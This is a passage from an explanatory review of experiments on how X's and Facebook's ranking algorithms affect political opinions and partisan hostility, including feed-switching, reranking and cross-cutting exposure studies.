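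Rare replies could still matter a great deal. If 6.8 of every 100 reactions are replies and all the others are treated as likes, the 2023 weights give replies 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so replies supply about two thirds of the total score. With the August 2026 weights, they supply about 42%. The loop is therefore plausible, though probably weaker under the newer weights. X had not published the weights it was using when the researchers collected the feeds.

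There is much less direct evidence. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies, split between the parties. With so few replies, the true correlation could easily be zero or positive rather than the measured −0.070. The measured correlation is also much weaker than the mismatch it is supposed to explain. If X's ranking had followed only Democrats' replies, one would expect a correlation nearer −0.07 than −0.229. A feedback loop that had run for years might have widened the gap, but the study recorded reactions for only 24 hours.

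The researchers had also saved the feeds before those 24 hours began, so the replies can show people's habits but cannot have caused the feeds. The feeds could even have influenced the replies, since people can reply only to posts they see. If, for some other reason, X showed Democrats more posts that clashed with their values, more of their replies would go to such posts. The popular article calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the paper says future work must test the mechanism causally.

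It is also unclear why Democrats fared worse. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein said that X may have more right-wing content or that Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with, but declined to choose between these explanations. The paper gives some support to the first. Posts that drew many likes, reposts and replies across X expressed values closer to Republicans' values. If X promotes popular posts, Democrats would see more posts that clash with their values even if they never replied to anything.

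The researchers' figures for which values X promoted also describe the participants as a group. Part of the partisan gap may therefore come from X promoting security and tradition in everyone's feed, which suits Republicans better. That would be another case of a feed leaning one way for everyone, and X would not need to learn what provokes each Democrat.

Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that populist and right-wing politicians provoke more reactions through insults and emotional content, so a model trained on reactions will favour them without any instruction from Musk. This fits the finding by Efstratiou and colleagues that right-leaning accounts posted more agitating content in 2023. To separate the explanations, researchers could run pairs of accounts that follow the same people, with one replying angrily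 to opponents and the other only liking posts from its own side. If replies are why X shows people posts they oppose, the two feeds should diverge.

### Seeing opponents without hearing their case

Pariser assumed that software would hide conservative posts from him because he clicked on his liberal friends' posts. That is a reasonable prediction for people who engage with allies and ignore opponents, but it fails for those who can't help arguing with opponents. If Tom presses "not interested" on every Democrat's posts while Maria replies to every Republican's, the same ranking could narrow his feed and fill hers with posts that provoke her. An average over many users could hide both effects.

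Maria's feed would show her plenty of opponents, but it might still tell her little about what most Republicans think. It would favour posts that annoy her enough to make her reply, and a careful argument for lower taxes may not make her angry.

Users may also see views they oppose when people on their own side share them to mock them. PsyPost's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* describes a study by Steve Rathje and colleagues of posts by liberal and conservative news outlets on Facebook and Twitter. Posts that referred to the other side were 35% to 57% more likely to be shared. When a Democrat quotes a Republican's remark to mock it, other Democrats who see the post also see the remark, but an audit that labels posts by author would count the post as in-party content. An audit that also counted the quoted remark could record exposure to both sides.

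Readers do not seem to mind posts from their own side that attack the other side much. In the 2023 simulation, choosing posts by readers' stated preferences removed many attacks on their own side but left attacks on the other side about as common. Maria would thus see fewer posts from Republicans attacking Democrats, but about as many from Democrats attacking Republicans.

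## What happens to political views when X's feed is changed?

Audits record what X shows people, but finding out whether a feed changes their views requires giving similar people different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Two teams have done this on X without the company's help. One paid people to stay on either the For You or the Following timeline for seven weeks in 2023, and those who switched to For You ended up slightly more conservative on current issues. The other reordered people's For You timelines during the 2024 election campaign, which slightly changed how warmly they felt towards the other party.

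### One assignment, two experiments

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who were on X at least several times a month. The 4,965 people who completed the study were about 50 years old on average, and 46% were Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed (For You) or the chronological one (Following). They offered $2.50 to anyone who kept to the assigned feed and returned for a second survey about seven weeks later.

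Before the study, 76% of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed and left the rest where they were, which gave the researchers two experiments:

- Switching on: of the people who began on the chronological feed, 580 moved to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed.
- Switching off: of the people who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 moved to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed.

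An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, and it found no effect on political attitudes. It did not test whether people's views change when they start using an algorithm.

### Opinions moved, party feeling did not

Gauthier and colleagues combined people's answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

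Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.017, a change slightly in the conservative direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If people's views depended only on the feed they were using at the time, the index should have moved by about −0.12. The table gives the unadjusted answers for three of the questions.

| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
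|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of people's priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched the algorithm on ended up giving answers close to those of people who had used it all along, and people who switched it off kept giving similar answers. Only the fourth group, who used the chronological feed throughout, answered differently.

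The researchers asked these questions only in the final survey, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. They infer the shift from differences between groups that random assignment should have made alike, and they also adjust their main estimates for traits such as party, age and education. The effects involve few people, with the 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations amounting to about 32 of the 580 people who switched the algorithm on.

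Most of the change in views was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups differed, and very few Democrats on either feed thought the investigations unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm on or off did not change how people felt about the parties. A measure combining party identification with affective polarisation moved by −0.004 standard deviations when people switched it on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. This measure covers 3,337 people and leaves out most independents, although independents were in the group whose opinions moved.

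A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, called this pattern typical of media effects. News coverage has long been known to influence which issues people consider important. She found the shift in opinions about the war in Ukraine more unusual.

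### What the algorithm added and removed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The language model Llama 3 labelled about 268,000 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic | Estimated difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
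| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The last column compares each person's two feeds, so it differs slightly from a simple subtraction. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm leaned right only relative to the accounts these people followed.

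Much of that lean seems to come from how the algorithm treats news. Liberal news posts fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and conservative ones from 3.2% to 1.3%. Both lost a little over half their share, but liberal news lost more posts because people had been seeing far more of it. Activists' share of the feed rose about equally on both sides, by 3.1 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. An algorithm that pushed down all news, whatever its politics, could therefore have produced much of the overall difference between conservative and liberal posts.

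This fits the view of Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting the engaging political posts happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. He also thought the changes in attitude came from this amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, since people who see more conservative posts may also be persuaded by them.

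Both political groups saw a larger share of conservative posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological feed. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. The increase for Democrats is the opposite of what a filter bubble would produce. Posts by activists fit a filter bubble better, because the algorithm promoted activists from each group's own side more strongly.

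Opinions did not shift most among the people whose feeds changed most. The conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw rose by almost three quarters, but their views barely changed. That share rose by only about 3% for Republicans and independents, who accounted for most of the shift in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people already inclined to agree with conservative messages are easier to persuade. If so, a small change in the political mix had a surprisingly large effect on them. Other features of the feed may also have mattered, such as the loss of news reports or the particular activists people saw. Möller was especially concerned about the loss of news, because people on the algorithmic feed saw less material that journalists had checked.

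### Do people keep following the activists they discover?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Suppose Tom has always used the Following timeline. He switches to the algorithmic For You feed, sees a conservative activist he had never heard of, and follows him. If Tom later goes back to Following, he will still see the activist's posts. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, so switching it off removes the recommendations but not the posts from those accounts.

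The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm followed a larger share of conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and of conservative activists (by 0.18). They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

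The new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the study. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people ran the extension in the final survey. If the same proportion of them started on each feed as in the whole sample, only about 145 started on the chronological feed.

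These results make it likely that the algorithm led some people to follow conservative activists, but they don't show that following the activists changed anyone's opinions. The researchers measured follows and opinions at the same time, so some people might have followed the activists because other posts had already moved them to the right.

No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on kept it on until the study ended, and the people who switched it off had mostly chosen which accounts to follow before the study began. Persistence is an inference from comparing these two groups. According to Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Graham, one of the two researchers who measured the 2024 jump in Musk's reach, similarly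 wrote that people's new follows endured after they switched back. To observe this directly, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for one group, switch it off some weeks later, and survey the same people each time.

### Could chance or selection explain the asymmetry?

The difference between the two experiments is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.141 (0.124 + 0.017), about 2.9 times the standard error implied by the published intervals and P values. The switching-off experiment was also three times as large, so it was precise enough to rule out a move back to the left of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

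The effect of switching the algorithm on is less certain. The estimates come from about 1,200 people, and many of the results only just pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The P values for three of the unadjusted comparisons, on X use, policy priorities and the Trump investigations, are 0.024, 0.023 and 0.022. A researcher who tests many outcomes will get some results like these by chance. Gauthier and colleagues point to their combined index, which counts as a single test and has a P value of 0.004. That is reasonable evidence that an effect exists, but its size could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to almost double. They chose the sample size to fit their budget, without calculating how many people they needed. When a study is barely large enough to detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

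The division by starting feed also matters. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the experiment before it began and listed political attitudes, including views on Ukraine, among its main outcomes. The public part of the registration describes a comparison between everyone on the algorithmic feed and everyone on the chronological one. It does not mention splitting people by the feed they started with, although some of its fields are hidden. Without the split, the average effect of being on the algorithmic feed can be estimated from the two results:

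0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.017 standard deviations

An effect of that size would be indistinguishable from zero. Splitting the sample still makes sense, because starting to use an algorithm and giving one up may have different consequences. But Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) for *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that the asymmetry was the most striking finding and that the team had not expected the effects to run so clearly in one direction. An explanation that researchers adopt after seeing a surprising result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

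The most serious difficulty for that explanation is that people on the chronological feed had chosen to leave X's default. They were more likely than the others to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). These differences can explain why the two groups responded differently, though not the effect of switching the algorithm on, because people were randomly assigned within each group.

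Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these traits to predict who would use the chronological feed, but the predictions did not help identify who would respond to the switch. They say they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. Someone who dislikes having software choose their posts may also react differently when a researcher turns it on.

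The ranked timeline had been X's default for years, so many people in the chronological group had presumably used it before turning it off. If the algorithm has a lasting effect by changing which accounts people follow, it should already have affected them. Perhaps it recommended different accounts before 2023, or perhaps they had ignored its suggestions. Either way, the experiment did not measure the effect of using X's algorithm for the first time.

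Non-compliance is a smaller concern. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension showed a similar rate (89%) among those who installed it. People who ignored their assignment would usually make the groups more alike, which would hide an effect rather than create one. The result also held when the researchers counted only people whose compliance they had observed.

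People who had to change feeds dropped out of the study more often than those who did not, at 22.7% against 20.9%. Möller found this striking, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers calculated how far selective drop-out could have distorted their estimates and concluded that it did not drive the results.

Widmer told Dolan that effects of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations are small by the field's standards, but that they appeared within seven weeks, and many people have used such feeds for years. The effect may not keep growing with each year of use, however. In the table above, people who had used the algorithm before and throughout the study were no more conservative overall than people who had just switched to it, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

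### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between feeds changes thousands of posts at once, so it cannot show which ones matter. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the position of only one kind of post in the For You timeline. A 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the same experiment in more detail.

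The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a person's feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Stanford University (2025) gives the example of a post calling for the other party's supporters to be jailed. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

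In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The researchers left everyone's feed alone for three days and then ran two separate experiments for seven:

- Reduced exposure, with 727 people: the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group.
- Increased exposure, with 529 people: the extension inserted extra hostile posts into the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

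Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University that they had not removed anything. That is true of the first experiment, in which people could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. In the second, the researchers had to add posts from other participants' feeds because they could not access all the posts on X.

The day after the study ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of change in the United States, where feelings towards the other party have cooled by roughly 0.7 degrees a year. They found no significant difference in the effects between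 Democrats and Republicans.

Each interval comes close to zero, so neither experiment would be convincing alone. Together they are stronger evidence, because they used different people and found opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts made no difference, two such experiments would both find statistically significant effects in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 attempts (0.025²).

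The sizes of the two effects are harder to reconcile. Removing nearly all the hostile posts warmed people by about two degrees, so if the effect were proportional, adding 23% more should have cooled them by only about half a degree (2.11 × 23.1 / 91.2). That figure is within the second experiment's interval, so its estimate of 2.48 degrees may be too high. The inserted posts may also have been unusually effective, because the researchers chose ones that matched each participant's political attitudes.

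Participants also answered short surveys in the feed. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about five points less angry, and those who saw more were about five points angrier. By the final survey, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group. The effect on feelings about the other party was still there a day later, but nobody measured it after that.

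The sample and timing limit how widely the result applies. The researchers accepted only people who identified with a party, used X in a desktop browser and had at least 5% political posts in their feed, a rule that excluded about a quarter of those screened. They ran the study during a heated campaign and were recruiting when someone tried to kill Trump in July. The effect would probably be smaller for people who use X on a phone and see few political posts.

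Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that platforms have a strong incentive to leave hostile political posts alone because they bring engagement. The experiment gives this only weak support. People who saw fewer hostile posts did not spend significantly less time on X, nor did they like and repost a significantly smaller share of posts. Hostile posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts. A small loss could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and 727 people would be too few to detect it.

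### Why did feelings change in only one of the studies?

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, and their study was precise enough to have detected a small one. Their estimate for switching on the algorithmic feed was −0.004 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, the two-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found would be about 0.1 standard deviations, well outside that interval.

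However, the two teams measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues combined the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties with party identification, which rarely changes within weeks. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party in their final survey. Suppose Maria rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25, and a few weeks of angry posts lower both ratings by two degrees. Piccardi's measure would show that she has become colder towards Republicans, but Gauthier's would show no change because the gap is still 55.

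The experiments also changed different parts of the feed. Someone who moves from Following to For You sees less than half as much news, more entertainment, and posts from many new accounts. Some of these changes could improve a person's mood towards opponents while others worsen it. Commenting on the reordering experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, Quattrociocchi said that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect.

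That explanation is less convincing because For You probably contained more hostility than Following. In the timelines that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023, ranking made hostility to opponents about a fifth more common in political posts. This is close to the 23% increase that made people feel colder towards opponents in 2024. The figures are only loosely comparable, because Milli and colleagues relied on readers' judgements, while Piccardi and colleagues counted a post as hostile if it had four features from a list of eight. Still, if the 2024 results applied to the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues would perhaps have found some cooling.

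Timing may account for the rest. Participants in the 2024 study rated their opponents one day after a week of altered feeds, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Those in the 2023 study answered after seven weeks, more than a year before the election. They might have grown used to the angrier posts, or had less reason to connect them with people who vote for the other party.

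## Does seeing more of the other side reduce hostility?

A feed that hides opposing views makes readers more polarised only if seeing those views would have moderated their opinions or made them less hostile to the other side. Researchers have tested this by changing the political mix of what people see. In some experiments people became slightly less hostile, in others there was no measurable change, and in one some participants moved further from the other side.

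### Contact or backlash?

The idea that seeing more of the other side reduces hostility draws on research into contact between rival groups. People who get to know members of the other group may drop their stereotypes and become more willing to compromise. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes findings that affective polarisation rose after people interacted in like-minded groups and fell after they interacted in mixed ones.

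These were interactions between people, but on X Maria mostly encounters Republicans through posts by politicians and commentators. She may read such a post only to argue with it in her head, and end up more convinced that she was right. Psychologists call this a backfire effect and attribute it to motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. The effect is disputed because two later studies failed to reproduce it for corrections of false facts.

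### Paid to follow the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested both predictions on Twitter. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group of them $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups on the other side. People could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts and identifying an animal whose picture the bot had posted and then deleted.

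Participants answered ten policy questions before and after, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats who got it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, indistinguishable from no change.

The researchers call the Republicans' shift substantial. Their estimates are larger for people who paid more attention, reaching 0.60 points for those who answered every weekly question correctly, but this is not separate evidence that closer readers moved further. This kind of estimate assigns the whole group's shift to the people who complied, so it rises mainly because much the same effect is divided among fewer people. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who got the offer (17%) answered everything correctly, and dividing the group's 0.12-point shift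 by 0.17 gives about 0.7.

The difference between the parties is also less certain than it looks. The Republicans' backlash exceeded the Democrats' by about 1.9 standard errors (calculated from the published figures), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause of their result. The bot added politics to people's feeds as well as opposing views, and its posts came from elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. The researchers also mainly measured people's opinions on policy, not their feelings about the parties, so the experiment is weak evidence about hostility.

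### A few new outlets on Facebook

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a larger experiment, which used news organisations and paid nobody to follow them. Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, he offered a random third of them up to four liberal outlets to follow, such as MSNBC and the New York Times. He offered another third up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, and the rest got no offer. Participants could follow an outlet with one click, after which Facebook's ranking determined which of its posts they saw.

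About half of those offered opposing outlets followed at least one. In the next two weeks, people in this group saw 31 more posts from the outlets than they otherwise would have, on top of some 2,300 posts of all kinds. These figures come from participants who installed a browser extension on a computer, so they exclude phone use. The extra posts raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79%, from 1.7 in two weeks to about three.

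Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on a five-measure index of affective polarisation than those offered outlets from their own side. The gap between their feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 degrees for those who accepted the offer. The difference on the index is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the thermometer result alone is not.

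Whether people got liberal or conservative outlets had almost no effect on their views of the issues and politicians in the news, a difference of 0.005 standard deviations. Levy also found no sign that the average effect was small because some people had been persuaded while others had reacted against what they read.

His preferred explanation is that people came to understand why the other party holds its positions but weren't persuaded by the reasons. The largest change was in how hard people found it to see things from a party's point of view. Participants did not become much better informed or come to see the opposing party as less extreme.

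### What Facebook's ranking held back

People offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts in those two weeks, more than twice as many as people offered opposing outlets. To find out why, Levy broke exposure into three parts:

posts seen = outlets followed × share of the feed from each outlet × total posts viewed

Suppose people offered opposing outlets follow 1.5 of them on average, each outlet supplies 1% of the feed, and each person views 2,000 posts. Each person then sees 1.5 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 30 posts from those outlets. Suppose also that people offered like-minded outlets follow 2 on average, each outlet supplies 1.5% of the feed, and each person views 2,100 posts. Each of them then sees 63 posts from like-minded outlets. If people in the first group had followed 2 outlets, they would each have seen 10 more posts from opposing outlets. If Facebook had instead given each opposing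 outlet 1.5% of the feed, the same as a like-minded one, they would each have seen 15 more.

The numbers in this example are invented, but in Levy's real data, too, Facebook's ranking accounted for more of the difference than people's reluctance to follow opposing outlets did. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a filter bubble on any platform, because these people had asked for the posts. It does not show that Facebook sorts posts by political agreement. The ranking responds to past behaviour, and people may have clicked less on outlets that were new to them. Levy also looked for personalisation within outlets, such as a newspaper's conservative articles going to conservatives, and found none.

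He then estimated that if people saw equal amounts of news from both sides on Facebook, the gap in their ratings of the parties would shrink by about 3.9 degrees. But few people read such a balanced mix anywhere. If Facebook instead matched the mix of news sites people visited by other routes, the gap would shrink by only 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. The second estimate, which is small, is the better guide to how much Facebook itself adds to hostility, though both are rough extrapolations.

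### Less from one's own side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The team, which included academics and staff from Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed the ranking for some of 23,377 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block the results.

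The researchers ranked all posts lower if they came from friends, Pages and groups that Facebook's software classed as sharing a user's politics. The share of posts from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but the share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the space went to sources on neither side.

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers say they could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. When they weighted the results to represent Facebook users in general, their tests were less precise, so for most measures they could rule out only changes larger than about 0.1 standard deviations.

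The treatment was politically weaker than a cut of one third suggests. The average person viewed about 260 posts a day, so the number from opposing sources rose from roughly 55 to 71. The researchers classified sources rather than individual posts, so these included non-political posts, such as holiday photographs from a relative with opposing politics. For the median Facebook user, about 7% of posts are political and a similar share are news. If the 16 extra posts had the same mix, people saw perhaps one or two more political or news items a day from the other side.

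Participants also offset some of the change, because they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to opposing ones. Nyhan and colleagues add that people get political information from many places besides Facebook, and that it is hard to change minds during an election campaign. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, so they could not test whether a more one-sided feed would make people more hostile.

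### Twenty-three minutes of video

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided on a site they built to resemble YouTube. They recruited nearly 9,000 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Slanted lists had three videos on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other side, while balanced lists had two from each side.

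Slanted lists changed what people chose but had almost no consistent effect on their views of the policy or their feelings about the parties. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos changed opinions no more than a sequence that stayed equally partisan throughout.

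The treatment was again small. With slanted lists, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Over four choices, that is a quarter to half of one video. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not adapt to anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, susceptible group. But their result is evidence against the idea that a slanted list quickly radicalises most people who see it.

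### Larger doses and longer periods

Watching another television channel is a bigger change than seeing a few extra posts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, in late 2020 political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers, 92% of them Republicans. They paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and used regular quizzes to check that people were watching.

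The resulting article, Broockman and Kalla's *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), reports that Fox viewers who watched CNN learned from it and moderated their attitudes. They became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. They also became more negative about Donald Trump, but did not change party. Most went back to Fox afterwards, and many of the effects seem to have faded.

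In a longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One of these, Add News, inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each person's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

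Add News reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. The average for all five alternatives was 0.027, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The average is the more reliable result, because the researchers planned it in advance and it does not depend on picking the best of five. Only one of the other four alternatives had a significant effect by itself. It promoted thoughtful and compassionate posts and demoted insults and outrage. A version that only promoted such posts did not have a significant effect.

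Add News did not isolate the effect of opposing views, since it included outlets from people's own side and displaced other posts. It also did not improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its original purpose, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that changed online feeds or recommendations.

| Experiment | What changed | Length | Source of the content | Feelings about the parties | Political opinions |
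|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing posts a day | 1 month | Politicians, opinion leaders, media, nonprofit groups | Not the main outcome | Republicans more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations |
| Levy | About 2 extra opposing posts a day | 2 months | News outlets | Less polarised by 0.03 standard deviations | No change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | Friends, Pages and groups | No measurable change | No measurable change |
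| Liu and colleagues | Three in four recommendations on the same side instead of two | 23 minutes | Videos about one policy | No consistent change | Little change |
| Stray and colleagues (Add News) | Up to 15% of the feed from varied outlets | 6 months | News outlets | Less polarised by 0.044 standard deviations | Not reported |

Republicans in Bail and colleagues' experiment moved to the right on policy, while participants in Levy's became less hostile. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from treating opinions and feelings as the same thing, when one person could change in both ways. The findings conflict only on opinions, where Levy found no backlash.

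Levy suggests that an opposing politician upsets people more than an opposing newspaper does. He also points out that Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following the bot and asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking so that they would see the bot's posts. On Facebook, a conservative who can't stand MSNBC could ignore it.

Participants in the CNN experiment were also overwhelmingly Republican, and the researchers paid them to watch and quizzed them on what they saw, yet they moved towards the other side's views. Payment and party therefore can't fully account for the backlash on Twitter, which makes the source of the messages a more likely cause. News outlets might do better because, as Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, people judge the other side's media by inaccurate stereotypes, which contact with the outlets can correct. The comparison is imperfect,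 though, because the CNN viewers also gave up hours of Fox, and a television report differs from a tweet in many ways besides its author.

The null result on Facebook is compatible with Levy's if the true effect is very small. A reduction of 0.03 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out for Facebook users in general. They say their sample could detect an even smaller change, which makes the two results harder to reconcile. But they mostly replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones, whereas Levy compared people who received news from opposite sides.

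Even the favourable results are modest. A meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which Stray and colleagues cite, found that attempts to reduce partisan hostility narrowed the thermometer gap by 5.4 points on average. Most of these attempts were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last. A change to a feed has a smaller effect at any one time, but a platform can keep it in place.

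For X, the kind of opposing content matters more than the amount. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile political posts to people's feeds, they felt colder towards the other party. X's ranking favours posts that provoke replies, so the opposing posts it adds to Maria's feed may resemble the Twitter bot's more than a newspaper's. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which contact with opponents can increase polarisation if people react by moving further from their opponents' views. The paper compares this result with the sociologist Petter Törnberg's argument that social media polarises by bringing people into contact with others outside their local circles. The model is not fitted to data, and whether people react this way is contested. But if they do, breaking Maria's bubble by showing her more of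 the Republicans she argues with would make her more hostile.

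## Can such experiments show whether personalisation polarises a society?

Pariser worried about a society in which nearly everyone gets personalised news for years. In the experiments on X and Facebook, researchers changed the feeds of thousands of people for weeks or months and compared these people with others who kept their usual feeds. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a society from such a comparison, especially when they find no effect.

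### Three months without ranking

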